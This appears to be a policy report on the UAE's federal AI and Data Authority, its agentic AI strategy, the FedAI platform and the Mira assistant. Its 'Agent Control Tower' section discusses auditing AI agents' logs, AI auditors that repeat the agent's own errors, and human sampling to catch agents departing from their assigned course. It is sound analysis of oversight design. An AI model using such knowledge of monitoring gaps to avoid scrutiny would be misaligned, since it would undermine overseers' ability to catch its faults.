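Digital Dubai combines much of the work that the federal government still divides among several bodies. It runs the emirate's digital services and includes its data and statistics office. In 2025 Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, the Crown Prince, formed a Data and Statistics Committee chaired by Digital Dubai's director general, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed issues Resolution to form Data and Statistics Committee*. Its tasks are to integrate data governance, improve data exchange between government entities and develop uses of AI, according to Middle East AI News' *Dubai forms new government data & statistics committee*.

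The Dubai Future Foundation, a government body that promotes new technology, works on AI adoption. In October 2026 it was running an accelerator, a short programme for developing projects, across 33 entities. Al Olama, the Authority's chairman, also has a senior post at the foundation, so he should at least know what Dubai is building.

Both emirates also have popular apps of their own. Abu Dhabi's Tamm offers more than 1,200 services and DubaiNow more than 380, according to *Mira is a milestone* (Bin Bishr, 2026). Residents use them for tasks such as paying bills and renewing vehicle registrations, and any federal assistant will have to work alongside them.

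### Aligning the emirates without giving them orders

Although the Authority cannot make an emirate align its projects with federal ones, it can offer things that the emirates want.

A resident who moves from Abu Dhabi to Dubai might ask an AI agent in DubaiNow to register their car there. The agent would need Abu Dhabi's records of who owns the car and whether any fines are unpaid. Once the Authority has taken over the Government Service Bus and UAE Pass, it could publish a common format for these records, carry the request over the Service Bus and confirm the owner's identity through UAE Pass. Dubai would then not have to build its own links, but Abu Dhabi would still have to agree to release the records. If it refused, the Authority could complain to the Cabinet. In theory the seven rulers could settle the matter in the Supreme Council, but a dispute over car registration is unlikely to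 reach them.

The emirates already cooperate on official statistics through the National Statistics Committee, which reports to the Cabinet and includes the statistics centres or executive councils of all the emirates, according to FCSC's *Committees*. Its members agree on common methods, while each emirate keeps its own office. In October, for example, Abu Dhabi's statistics centre was promoting its own work on AI and industrial investment, Aletihad reported.

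The revision of the country's GDP figures will test the committee's approach. According to FCSC's schedule, Abu Dhabi and Dubai announced revisions of their own figures in the spring of 2026, before the national plan. On 23 July the Prime Minister approved a national programme to develop the statistical system, Aletihad reported. The head of Dubai's data and statistics office publicly backed it the next day, according to Al Bayan. FCSC is due to combine data from all seven emirates by the end of December and publish a single series on 30 March 2027.

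If the series appears on time, it will show that the emirates can agree on common rules without a federal order. But sharing records for AI agents will be harder. GDP is calculated mainly from totals and company accounts, whereas the agent in the car example needs a named person's record, and the emirate that releases it may be blamed if it leaks.

The Authority could make agreement easier by starting with the format of machine-readable rules. If Abu Dhabi and a federal ministry used the same format, an importer's software could check a shipment against both sets of rules. Neither government would have to give up control of its rules or hand over anyone's records. Abu Dhabi has a working pilot, so it might reasonably expect the federal government to adopt its format. The smaller emirates probably have more to gain from ready-made federal systems, because they have fewer people to share the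 cost of building their own.

The Prime Minister is Ruler of Dubai and the President is Ruler of Abu Dhabi, so either could also tell his own emirate's departments to cooperate where the mandate cannot require it. Whether he did would depend on his priorities, and the emirate could later change course without breaking any federal rule.

### A heart monitor in a Dubai hospital

Suppose a private hospital on the Dubai mainland gives patients a wearable heart monitor. The device sends readings over the mobile network to the supplier's servers, where AI software looks for dangerous rhythms and alerts the hospital's nurses.

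Several bodies are involved before a patient in a Dubai hospital can wear a connected monitor. The Emirates Drug Establishment, the federal regulator of medical products, decides whether the monitor may go on the market. TDRA approves its radio equipment and registers the provider of the connected service. The Dubai Health Authority licenses the hospital. Public health and telecoms are federal powers under the constitution, so the Emirates Drug Establishment and TDRA can apply their rules in Dubai without the emirate's consent.

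The responsible body then depends on what goes wrong:

| Problem | Who would normally deal with it | What the AI and Data Authority could do |
|---|---|---|
| The radio interferes with other equipment | TDRA | Little, unless it takes over connected devices |
| The software misses a dangerous rhythm | Emirates Drug Establishment | Propose legislation on medical AI |
| A nurse ignores an alarm | Dubai Health Authority | Nothing |
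| An attacker steals the readings | Health authorities, the police and, for a serious attack, the Cybersecurity Council | Help with the response |
| The supplier uses patients' delivery addresses for marketing without consent | UAE Data Office, which is not operating | Investigate, if it inherits the office's powers |

In the last two problems, one company's data falls under different rules. The readings are health data, so the 2019 health data law covers them, while the PDPL probably covers the delivery addresses. If the supplier were based in the DIFC, that zone's own commissioner would handle the marketing complaint.

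The Authority would have more influence over a federal hospital. Emirates Health Services, a federal entity, runs public hospitals and would have to follow the Authority's standards for data and AI. The Authority could, for example, require it to log every alert and every reading that the software dismissed. The private hospital could use the same monitor without keeping such a log, unless the Dubai Health Authority also required one.

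A missed alarm could involve several of these bodies. The network may have dropped the signal, the software may have misread it, or the nurse may have been busy with another patient. The patient's family would probably complain first to the Dubai Health Authority, which can examine what the hospital did. But the authority would need the supplier's records, and perhaps TDRA's help, to find out whether the alert arrived.

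## The case for and against a single body

Supporters of the merger argued in June 2026 that scattered data and weak coordination held back government AI, and that a single body in charge of data, standards and services could speed it up. The main objection is that the same body would promote AI, run the systems behind it and judge whether those systems follow the rules. Saudi Arabia has had a similar body since 2019.

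### The argument for one owner

24.ae's *الهيئة الاتحادية للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), published the day after the announcement, says that under the old arrangement some agencies ran separate systems and did not fully coordinate their databases, which made it harder to build AI that works across the whole government. The article predicts that a single body will set common standards and keep ministries from paying for the same technology twice. It also predicts fewer bureaucratic obstacles, because the Authority reports directly to the Cabinet.

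A single body would likely reduce the number of agreements ministries need in order to share data. If ten ministries each want records from the other nine for their AI agents, and every request needs its own agreement, they have up to 90 to negotiate. The Government Service Bus already connects them, but they still have to settle which records to release, in what format and for what purpose. An Authority that could impose one format and one set of conditions would make most of those negotiations unnecessary. It is unclear from the announcement whether it will have that power.

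Middle East AI News made the stronger claim on 14 June that the merger removes the fragmentation that research "consistently identifies as the primary barrier" to government AI. It cited a study by INSEAD and Yango.

### The INSEAD and Yango study

The study, *AI as Public Infrastructure*, came out on 14 May 2026, a month before the Prime Minister approved the Authority. Two of its three authors, Peter Zemsky and Pascale Balze, work at INSEAD. The third, Victor Butenko, is director of global partnerships at Yango Tech, according to the company.

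INSEAD's *New research reveals how the UAE is rethinking AI in Government* describes interviews with senior officials and AI leaders in the UAE and a comparison of the approaches of the UK, Singapore, the United States, the EU and China. It does not give the number of interviews or explain how the researchers chose the interviewees. The contributors it names come from the Dubai Future Foundation, Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement, the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala, and the AI companies Core42 and Inception. Several of them had therefore helped build what the study praises, and none represents a federal ministry.

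Middle East AI News' *The UAE has cracked the code on government AI* lists the five barriers that the researchers identified:

- fragmented and poorly governed data;
- weak coordination between government entities;
- a shortage of people who can translate between policy and technology;
- procurement rules too rigid for AI, which developers build and revise in stages;
- limited capacity to evaluate impact, risks and unintended consequences.

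The Authority's mandate covers data and coordination, and its training could ease the shortage of translators. Its announced functions do not include procurement. It may improve evaluation, but much of the work it would have to evaluate would be its own.

Nothing in this list makes fragmentation the main barrier. Yango Tech's *AI as Public Infrastructure* singles out procurement instead, because getting through purchasing rules can take as long as building an AI system. At the launch, Aidan Millar, Mubadala's head of AI enablement, said that the biggest obstacle was people, ahead of technology and data, and that top-down mandates were not the answer. A merger ordered from the top does little to remove that obstacle.

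The study's main examples also come from the emirates. They include Tamm, Abu Dhabi's app for government services, and a Dubai programme that narrowed 183 ideas for using AI to 15. Tamm offers some support for consolidation, since many agencies share one platform. But the researchers treat the differences between Abu Dhabi and Dubai as a strength. They attribute the country's progress, all of which came while the three federal bodies were still separate, to committed leadership, redesigned processes and the strategic use of procurement.

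Yango has a commercial interest in the study's conclusions. It sells AI for transport, logistics and mapping, and companies like it benefit when governments treat AI as basic infrastructure and buy it more quickly. That is a reason to be careful with the study's praise for the UAE, but the barriers may still be real. The federal government had itself described the problem of scattered records when it built the Service Bus, and its experience is better evidence for the data argument than the interviews are.

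### A body that checks its own work

24.ae praised the Authority as a unified "legislative and executive arm" for the next phase. The Authority cannot pass laws, but a critic would object to one body both making rules and carrying them out.

The Authority is to run the national data platform, write the data standard and ensure compliance, so it would be investigating itself if these failed. Suppose an AI agent refused housing support to 2,000 families because the platform had matched them with other people's salaries. An investigator would have to find out whether the platform was faulty, whether the standard was too loose and whether anyone had checked the agent before its launch. Al Olama has also led part of the programme to move half of government work to agents, so he would be slowing down his own project if he concluded that similar agents should be switched off.

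The Authority could also have a conflict of interest when regulating private companies it relies on. If it inherits the UAE Data Office's powers, it might receive a complaint that the company hosting its platform had sold customers' data. A heavy fine could disrupt that platform, so officials might keep finding more urgent cases, even without meaning to protect the company.

Morgan Lewis' concern that AI and digital government might crowd out data protection is a milder version of this objection, because more staff could fix a lack of attention but not a conflict of interest.

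### The independence test in EU law

Article 52 of the GDPR requires data protection regulators to act with "complete independence". The GDPR does not bind the UAE's federal government, but the article is a useful test because it breaks independence into requirements an outsider can check.

| What Article 52 requires | What is known of the Authority |
|---|---|
| The regulator's members take no instructions and are free from outside influence | It reports to the Cabinet, and its chairman is a serving minister who runs the Prime Minister's Office |
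| They have no other job that is incompatible with their duties | The chairman has led part of the AI agent programme and chairs a business chamber |
| The regulator has the money, staff and equipment it needs | The government has announced a transfer of resources, without amounts |
| It chooses its own staff, who answer only to its members | Unknown |
| It has a separate, public budget, and audits do not affect its independence | No known budget |

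As announced, the Authority would fail the requirement on instructions and probably the one on other jobs. Whether it meets the other requirements depends on its founding law and budget.

A promise in the founding law not to interfere would probably not be enough. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Austria had violated an older law that also required complete independence, even though Austrian law freed the members of the country's data protection commission from instructions. The court ruled this way because the member who managed the commission's daily work was a federal official under a superior's supervision, the commission's office was part of the Federal Chancellery, and the Chancellor had a right to information about everything the commission did. The Authority's ties to the government are even closer, because its chairman is a minister.

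Article 52 does not forbid a regulator from doing other work, and several European data protection regulators also handle freedom of information. The UAE could therefore keep the merger and still reduce the conflict. Its founding law could give data protection to a commissioner inside the Authority with a fixed term, separate staff and a separate budget. The chairman could not instruct or dismiss the commissioner, who could then investigate the platform that hosts the families' records without permission from the people who run it.

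The UAE Data Office was attached to the Cabinet, so the merger did not end an independent regulator. The office might also have failed the same test, although it would have had no AI programme to defend.

A regulator's independence could also have economic value. The GDPR requires the European Commission to consider whether a country has an effective, independent regulator when deciding whether companies may send personal data there without extra safeguards. Approval would benefit a mainland company hoping to process European customers' records.

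### Saudi Arabia's Data and AI Authority

The closest precedent is the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), which a royal order created in August 2019 and placed under the Prime Minister. SDAIA absorbed the National Information Center, which already ran central government databases, and gained two new bodies, the National Data Management Office and the National Center for Artificial Intelligence.

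SDAIA runs large systems, including the National Data Bank, which brings together data from government bodies, and Estishraf, an analysis platform for government decision-makers. SDAIA won a United Nations public service award for the two in 2026, according to Akhbaar24's *سدايا تفوز بجائزة الأمم المتحدة للخدمة العامة 2026*. SDAIA also runs Tawakkalna, which began as a Covid-19 permit app and now offers government services.

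Saudi Arabia and the UAE both adopted data protection laws in September 2021. The UAE put an office that did not yet exist in charge of its law, while Saudi Arabia chose SDAIA, which had been operating for two years. The Saudi government still postponed and amended its law. The law and its implementing regulations took effect on 14 September 2023, and organisations had a year to comply, according to the Saudi chapter of *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, by Saleh, Ahmad and colleagues.

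SDAIA's role as regulator was supposed to be provisional. Baker McKenzie explains that the role might pass to the National Data Management Office after two years, depending partly on how mature the country's data sector was. But that office is part of SDAIA, as Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Continues National Awareness Efforts on Personal Data Protection Law* shows, so the move would not create a separate regulator. SDAIA was still enforcing the law in 2026, after the two years had passed.

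Committees at SDAIA decide the cases. They can investigate, review evidence, and issue warnings, fines and corrective orders, according to Alsubaie's *Saudi Arabia's data protection authority steps up enforcement*. A&O Shearman's *Enforcement of the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law* puts the maximum fine at SAR 5 million (about $1.3 million) per violation. SDAIA also issued the rules the committees follow, according to Clyde & Co's *Enforcement of the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law is live* (2026).

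In 2025 the committees issued 48 decisions that confirmed violations and imposed penalties, the Saudi newspaper Okaz reported. Organisations had collected or disclosed personal data unlawfully, protected it poorly or sent people advertising without their consent. Alsubaie calls these the first substantive wave of decisions under the law.

Akhbaar24's *"سدايا" تغرّم وتنذر جهات خالفت نظام حماية البيانات الشخصية* (2026) reports that SDAIA announced more fines and warnings in late June 2026. Some organisations had failed to report a data breach within 72 hours, and others had not appointed a data protection officer when they needed one. Okaz's report does not give the number of decisions or identify the offenders, and the total for 2026 is not known.

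By July, SDAIA was also sending registered organisations a form that required evidence of their compliance, according to Clyde & Co's *The Saudi Personal Data Protection Law Compliance Verification Form* (2026). The form lets SDAIA find problems before anyone complains.

In October SDAIA acted as both rule-maker and promoter. It sought public comment on changes to the law's implementing regulations, including the provisions on storing personal data, according to Al Watan's *سدايا تطرح تعديلات لائحة حماية البيانات الشخصية* (2026). It also invited private companies to test new products that use personal data under its direct supervision, as Akhbaar24's *"سدايا" تفتح التسجيل لمسار حماية البيانات الشخصية* (2026) reported. Such a scheme can catch mistakes early. But if a product tested this way later leaked its users' medical histories, SDAIA's committees would have to judge something their colleagues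 had helped develop.

### How far the Saudi precedent applies

A defender of the merger can reply that a combined body may at least act where separate ones did not. Morgan Lewis, which expects the Authority to finally start enforcing the PDPL, comes close to this view. The Saudi record supports it. Within about 16 months of the end of the grace period, SDAIA had penalised dozens of organisations for how they handled people's data. The DIFC fined more often in 2024, but mostly for missed paperwork, and the UAE mainland had no working regulator.

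However, SDAIA may have done better because it had a leader and employees when the law arrived, which the UAE Data Office did not, rather than because it combined the functions. The commissioners in the DIFC and the ADGM enforce their rules without running a national AI programme, so a separate federal regulator with a director and a budget might have done as well as SDAIA. The Authority could still have the same advantage, because it would bring the PDPL into an organisation that already has staff.

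The Saudi figures are also weak evidence about self-policing. Unlike the PDPL, the Saudi law covers public bodies, but the article under which the committees issue fines and warnings applies only to private individuals and organisations. Public bodies discipline their own employees. SDAIA's known work with government on the law is mostly training, such as the eight workshops it held for 267 government entities in the second half of 2025. SDAIA has therefore shown that it can fine a shop for unwanted advertising, but not that it can stop a ministry's AI system or admit a fault in its own data bank, which are much harder. The UAE's Authority would start with the harder task of policing government, because its announced compliance role covers only federal entities.

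Outsiders cannot check whether SDAIA is lenient with its partners, because the announcements don't name offenders or list individual fines. If the UAE's Authority published its decisions with the companies' names, as the ADGM has done, a journalist could at least compare those names with the Authority's list of suppliers.

The Saudi precedent is weakest on data sharing, the main argument for the merger. Saudi Arabia is a unitary state, so SDAIA can combine government records without the consent of member governments like the UAE's seven emirates. SDAIA's National Data Bank suggests that the Authority could combine the records of federal ministries, but not that it could obtain Dubai's or Abu Dhabi's.

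## August to November 2026: the agentic AI strategy, FedAI and Mira

The government kept expanding its AI agent programme while the Authority's legal status was unsettled. On 9 August 2026, more than 100 federal officials met in Dubai to begin bringing AI into planning and policy-making. In the last week of November, the government presented Mira, an AI assistant for public services, and the Cabinet approved a strategy for agentic AI and a shared platform called FedAI.

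### AI in policy-making

The National Committee for the Agentic AI Project, chaired by Al Gergawi, the Minister of Cabinet Affairs, organised the August workshop, which opened the programme's "strategic track". According to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* (2026), the track covers seven areas: strategy, forecasting, policy, the government's organisation, performance and innovation, and the country's competitiveness abroad.

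Mistakes in this kind of work are harder to find than mistakes in office tasks. If the tax agent misreads an invoice, an auditor can check its result against the invoice. If a ministry builds schools in the wrong district because of an agent's forecast, the mistake may take years to appear. By then it would be hard to tell how much of the mistake came from the forecast and how much from the officials who relied on it.

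Officials at the workshop also set out "task classification frameworks", according to *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026), an agency report carried by Webindia123. Such a framework could separate tasks an agent may finish alone from those that need an official's approval, but no published version is known.

Middle East AI News expects the move into executive decision-making to test the principle "human leads, AI enables". Its article also describes a longer-term aim of using AI platforms to execute decisions across the federal government in real time without human intervention, which is hard to reconcile with that principle.

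### The Cabinet's decisions of 25 November

The Prime Minister called the new plan the first comprehensive government strategy for agentic AI. The state news agency's account, in Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), gives four targets besides the move of half of government work to AI agents:

- train 80,000 federal employees;
- cut the time needed to carry out operations and develop strategies by at least 50%;
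- improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%;
- keep at least 90% of agentic AI models and systems within secure government infrastructure.

The first is the easiest to check, although a count of people trained does not measure what they learned. The Cabinet had approved the training plan in May.

The time target could refer to how long people wait or to how long employees work. Suppose a permit takes ten days, but an official spends only two hours on it and the file sits in queues for the rest. An AI agent that halves the official's work would save one hour and leave the applicant waiting almost ten days, while one that removes the queues could cut the wait to a day without saving the official any time.

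At Mira's launch, Sultan Al Jaber, the Minister of Industry and Advanced Technology, said that his ministry had combined 15 services for industrial investors into one and cut some transactions from five days to five minutes, 24.ae reported. The number of boxes that an applicant has to fill in fell from 275 to zero. The ministry also saved its employees about 14,600 working hours a year, roughly the work of eight people. These gains began with a redesign of the procedures after the ministry had listened to investors, so they are weak evidence of what AI agents alone can do.

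Whether the government meets the infrastructure target depends on what it counts. If it counts agents, it can meet the target by running 90 out of 100 on secure government systems, even if the other ten handle most of the personal data. A target based on the share of sensitive records handled on those systems would avoid this.

### What a 90% improvement in accuracy could mean

The accuracy target needs a definition before anyone can test it. Take an office that makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 10% of them wrong. The Cabinet's phrase has at least three possible meanings:

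| Meaning | Accuracy afterwards | Mistakes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes fall by 90% | 99% | 1,000 |
| Accuracy reaches 90% | 90% | 10,000, as before |
| Accuracy rises by 90% of its present level | 171% | Impossible |

Only the first is both possible and useful for this office. The second would let an office that is already 95% accurate get worse. An office could achieve the third only if it currently got fewer than about 53% of its decisions right.

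If the government means fewer mistakes, the November target is slightly more modest than Al Gergawi's goal in May of improving the accuracy and quality of decisions by 100%, which would mean making no mistakes at all.

Even with a clear definition, the office would have to measure its mistakes before it introduced an agent, or it could not prove that the agent had reduced them. It would also need to check enough files. If an agent is wrong in 2% of cases, a random sample of 100 files has about a 13% chance of containing no mistakes, and a manager might conclude that the agent was perfect. In 1,000 files, the same agent would make about 20 mistakes, enough to at least suggest that it had missed a 1% target.

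"Quality" is even harder to measure, because the government can count incorrect tax bills but not errors in a national tourism strategy. It could ask users or outside experts to rate such work, but a 90% rise in a rating would be hard to compare with a 90% fall in incorrect tax bills.

### FedAI, the shared platform

FedAI, also called the National Integrated Agentic AI Ecosystem, is meant to give federal entities one environment for building and running AI agents. The Cabinet describes it as secure, flexible and "sovereign", a word governments use for systems under national control. CairoScene's *UAE Government Announces 17 Partners for Federal Agentic AI Platform* (2026) refers to government-controlled infrastructure.

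Its National AI Gateway is a single secure point of access. The Cabinet has given no technical details, but if it works as gateways for AI models usually do, a ministry's agent would send its request to the gateway instead of directly to a technology company. The gateway would check that the agent has permission, remove any data the model should not receive, pass the request to a suitable model and record the exchange. The Ministry of Finance, for example, could then replace one company's model with another's without rebuilding every agent that used it.

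If agents all depend on a single gateway and it fails, they may all stop at once, so ministries would need a way to do the agents' work by hand.

The platform also lets entities share what they build. One ministry might develop an agent that checks suppliers' invoices, and ten others could adapt it instead of paying for their own. They would also copy its faults, so if the agent read 4 March as 3 April, all eleven ministries might pay their suppliers late. Somebody therefore has to track who uses each shared agent and send out corrections. The Authority would suit this job because its mandate covers standards for federal entities.

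On the same day, the Cabinet added a section on AI procurement to the federal government's financial policies. The INSEAD and Yango researchers had listed rigid procurement rules among the main barriers to government AI, so the new section could matter as much to ministries as the platform. The Cabinet also approved a National Zero Trust Security Policy. A zero-trust network checks every request for access, even from inside, so an attacker who took over one ministry's agent could not automatically use it to open another ministry's records.

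FedAI may depend on systems the Authority is due to take over. TDRA's FedNet already provides federal entities with a private network and cloud, but the Cabinet did not specify in its account whether FedAI will run on it.

### The companies involved

Two days after the Cabinet meeting, Sheikh Hamdan, the Crown Prince of Dubai and a Deputy Prime Minister, announced FedAI's first 17 partners. They are to give government entities access to models, platforms and other AI technology, Gokulan reported. The full list was still unpublished on 29 November, according to CairoScene.

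One company, the UAE-based Arabic.AI, had confirmed that it was taking part. It said it would provide Arabic-language AI suited to government entities' data and infrastructure. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) also names Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud, without giving a source. These names are plausible but unconfirmed. Three of the four are among the government's training partners, so Faisal may have partly confused that list with this one.

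Ata (2026), in *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*, gives the official list of training companies: Etisalat, Inception42, Presight, ai71, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Accenture. They will run courses, labs and workshops at several levels, and the programme includes a learning platform that uses AI agents. The trainees range from ministers and senior executives to new recruits, according to The Week's *Human-centric AI* (2026).

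Ata describes the partnerships as a way to develop expertise among Emirati employees, while the Cabinet's target of 80,000 refers to federal employees in general. Foreign employees may receive other training, or the official wording may be imprecise.

Most of the nine companies also sell technology that the trainees might later use or buy. Inception42 planned to start deploying agents across the federal government in the third quarter of 2026, according to Circuit's *Abu Dhabi’s Inception42 installs AI agents across UAE government*. Inception42's chief executive, Ashish Koshy, said the rollout had a fixed timetable and that government agencies were beginning to use the systems. A company can teach people to use its own product, but it has less reason to teach them when a competitor's product, or no AI at all, would work better. The government could reduce this problem by having its own staff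 teach trainees how to choose and evaluate systems.

### The Agent Control Tower

Al Olama described the Agent Control Tower at a panel discussion in Dubai in October, and his account is the best official source for it. Sky News Arabia's *كيف تراقب الإمارات الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (2026) called this the first time the UAE had revealed the tower. The Cabinet's summary of the November strategy does not mention it, and no technical description or legal basis for it is known.

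Emarat Al Youm reported that one purpose of auditing the tower's logs is to reduce the risk that an agent departs from the course set for it. AI systems and employees share the auditing, but Al Olama did not explain how they divide it.

AI probably has to do most of the auditing. Suppose agents make a million decisions a year, and an auditor needs five minutes to check one. A full-time auditor could check about 20,000 a year, so the government would need about 50 to check them all. An AI auditor could instead scan every record for simple warning signs, such as an agent that opened a medical file to renew a driving licence. Human auditors could then examine the flagged cases and a random sample of the rest.

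The random sample matters because an AI auditor can make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. If both use the same model and misapply the same exemption in a tax rule, the auditor will approve every wrong bill. An experienced tax official might notice the error after reading a few. Ministries could also sample refusals more heavily than approvals, since a wrong refusal usually does the applicant more harm.

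Al Olama spoke of the tower as already existing at the federal level. It is unknown whether it covers all four agents launched in May, or the systems that Inception42 is supplying.

### One request through Mira

The Prime Minister launched Mira, the part of the programme that most people will notice, on 23 November in front of about 1,000 federal officials. It is to be a personal assistant on a phone that gives people a single place to request government services. Users describe what they need in their own language, and Mira identifies the responsible entity and completes the transaction.

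The first services, due in March 2027, will cover residency, identity documents, passport renewals, education and health care (Saseendran, 2026, *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*). The government aims to add all its other services by the end of 2027. On 25 November the Cabinet ordered every federal entity to connect its services on an approved but unpublished timetable.

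Suppose an accountant from India who lives in Sharjah wants to renew her residence permit in April 2027. She changed jobs in January, and one government database still shows her old employer. Her request might go like this:

1. **Identity.** She opens Mira and asks in Malayalam to renew her permit. The Prime Minister said that Mira will know who the user is, but the launch reports don't explain how. UAE Pass, the national digital identity, is the obvious way to log in.
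2. **Consent.** Mira needs records from several agencies. It could ask her permission for each one, ask once for all of them, or treat her request as permission. The government has not announced which.
3. **Records.** Mira collects the data and documents that agencies already hold, so she doesn't have to upload them. The Government Service Bus could carry these requests, though its role in Mira is also unconfirmed.
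4. **Action.** Mira prepares the application, presents the documents on her behalf and coordinates with the agencies. The government has not specified whether she will see the finished application before Mira submits it.
5. **Correction.** The application names her old employer, so the residency authority refuses it. She needs someone to correct the record, reopen the case and extend her current permit in the meantime. No procedure for this is known.

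A confirmation screen between the third and fourth steps would probably have prevented the refusal, because she would have seen the wrong employer's name. It would add perhaps a minute to the process.

The paper contract from her new employer may also carry little weight, because the Cabinet's April policy makes digital records the official source of core data. This helps when the records are right, since she doesn't have to prove facts the state already has on record. When a record is wrong, she has to persuade an agency to correct its database, and Mira may keep using the old entry until it does.

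Mira may also act before anyone asks. Mohamed Rashid bin Taliah, an Assistant Minister of Cabinet Affairs, said Mira would process service requirements proactively, according to Saseendran. If Mira detected that the permit was about to expire and started the renewal itself, there would be no request from the accountant to treat as her consent.

The government plans to connect every service to Mira by the end of 2027, but to move only half of its work to AI agents by 2028. For many requests, Mira will therefore pass a well-prepared file to an office where employees still make the decision, so the accountant might finish her part in two minutes and then wait as long as before for an answer.

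### Privacy

Mira could bring together information from many public services. In the Prime Minister's examples, a parent could ask how a child is doing at a public school, a patient could follow appointments and speak to a doctor, and a pensioner could ask about payments. Today, someone who wanted all this information about one family would have to get into several systems. With Mira, an unlocked phone might be enough, unless Mira requires another identity check before showing sensitive records.

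At the end of August, Aletihad (2026) quoted a commentator, Al Hajeri, who argued that frameworks for government AI should cover privacy, data governance, transparent algorithms and continuous risk assessment. Al Hajeri also wanted governments to keep control of critical data and infrastructure. FedAI partly provides that control, and the zero trust policy should make attacks harder.

Privacy also depends on which government entities can read a person's records. A secure platform can keep criminals away from the accountant's medical file and still let the residency authority read it. The PDPL would not prevent this, because it exempts government entities. The April policy of collecting data once and sharing it makes limits on access more important, since people can no longer protect themselves by giving each office only what it needs. The government could set these limits itself, for example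 by having Mira show users which entity opened which record and when.

### Liability for agents' errors

The Week names two related risks: wrong decisions, and the difficulty of establishing who is accountable when an agent acts across several systems. In the accountant's case, at least four parties could be accountable. One agency failed to update its old record, Mira relied on that record without asking the accountant, and the residency authority refused the application. A technology company may also have supplied a model that overlooked a newer record in another database.

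The government makes each ministry and federal entity responsible for its own part of the programme. This works well enough for an agent that stays inside one ministry. If the procurement agent orders 5,000 chairs instead of 500, the ministry that used it has to deal with the supplier. But Mira is designed to work across entities, and each entity in the accountant's case could reasonably say that its own system had worked correctly.

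Being responsible for a programme also differs from being liable for harm. A minister might receive a poor assessment because an agent failed, but that would not compensate the accountant if she lost her job when her permit expired. There is no known special rule on compensation for agents' errors, so she would have to rely on general liability law and show who caused the harm, even though the government holds the evidence. The control tower's records could help if the government let her see them.

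Making the entity that issues a decision answerable to the applicant for every mistake behind it, whoever made it, would solve much of this. That entity could then recover the cost from the other entity or the supplier, and the accountant would have one office to deal with. The new procurement rules could support this by requiring suppliers to keep logs and pay for certain faults. They may already do so, but their content is not public.

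### Human control

The government has described people's role in quite different ways. In April, according to the Dubai Media Office, it announced that half of its sectors and services would move to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making". By August the principle was that humans lead. The Week describes the current approach this way: agents carry out and coordinate work, while officials set priorities and exercise judgment over consequential matters.

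That leaves open which matters are consequential. Refusing a residence permit is surely consequential for the person concerned, but an office that handles thousands of them a week may see each one as routine. The Week, in an article for Indian readers, suggests a clearer line, in which agents find cases, gather evidence and make recommendations, and people decide whenever someone might lose a benefit or a pension. Abu Dhabi's pilot on food imports already follows a similar rule. Such a rule slows decisions because a person has to read the file.

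At the October panel, Al Olama called for international rules, with clear commitments and deadlines, to stop autonomous systems from deciding to kill people or launch weapons, Emarat Al Youm reported. He also warned that accidents could undermine trust in AI if countries failed to agree on its risks. Other speakers at the World Economic Forum meeting wanted people to stay at the centre of decisions more generally, according to Sky News Arabia's *اختبار الثقة* (2026). Nearly all the decisions a civilian government makes are less serious than launching a missile but more serious than correcting spelling, and there is still no public list of which ones an agent may not make alone.

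Bin Bishr argued on 30 November that people must control their AI agents. For Mira, this could mean letting users stop a transaction halfway, undo it within a day or ask for an employee instead. These options would protect users even when no official had reviewed the case.

The OECD's *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, classifies the April plan as a "hazard" and links it to accountability and human autonomy. The classification is less serious than it sounds, because it means only that the plan could go wrong and doesn't estimate how likely that is. An AI system generated it from news articles, and the entry notes that nobody had reported any harm.

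### Who runs the programmes

Al Gergawi's side of the government leads most of this work. None of the November announcements is known to give the Authority a role, and Ata, Gokulan and CairoScene describe the programmes without mentioning the Authority.

| Programme | Who leads or presents it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI strategy | National Committee, under Al Gergawi | Approved by the Cabinet |
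| Strategic track | National Committee | Started in August |
| FedAI | No operator named | Approved, first partners announced |
| Training | National Committee, with Ohood Al Roumi | Partnerships launched |
| Agent Control Tower | Described by Al Olama, no operator named | Said to exist |
| Mira | Al Gergawi and the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs | Due to open in March 2027 |

Sources differ on the committee's name. Saseendran lists Al Gergawi as chairman of both a taskforce and an Executive Committee, which suggests these may be separate bodies. 24.ae calls Mira a product of the "National AI Committee", formed on the President's instructions and overseen by Sheikh Mansour. This is probably the National Committee under a shorter name, since it has the same overseer and the same 50% target.

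The AI Authority's mandate includes training, but the Federal Authority for Government Human Resources is also likely to be responsible for it. Its chair, Al Roumi, the Minister of State for Government Development and the Future, spoke for the programme alongside Al Gergawi. The two authorities will have to agree on which training each provides.

FedAI and the control tower fit the AI Authority's mandate most closely, since it covers data platforms, digital services and AI standards. Al Olama, the Authority's chairman, attended the announcement of FedAI's partners, but Gokulan gives only his ministerial title. His presence doesn't prove that either the Authority or the AI Office runs the platform. According to the Dubai Media Office, he was also present when Al Gergawi briefed the Prime Minister on the agent project.

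Mira will be the most awkward to divide. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs presents it, federal entities must connect to it, and it will probably need the login and data exchange systems that TDRA runs and the Authority is due to take over. If that transfer happened in spring 2027, the teams behind UAE Pass and the Service Bus would change employers just as the public started using Mira.
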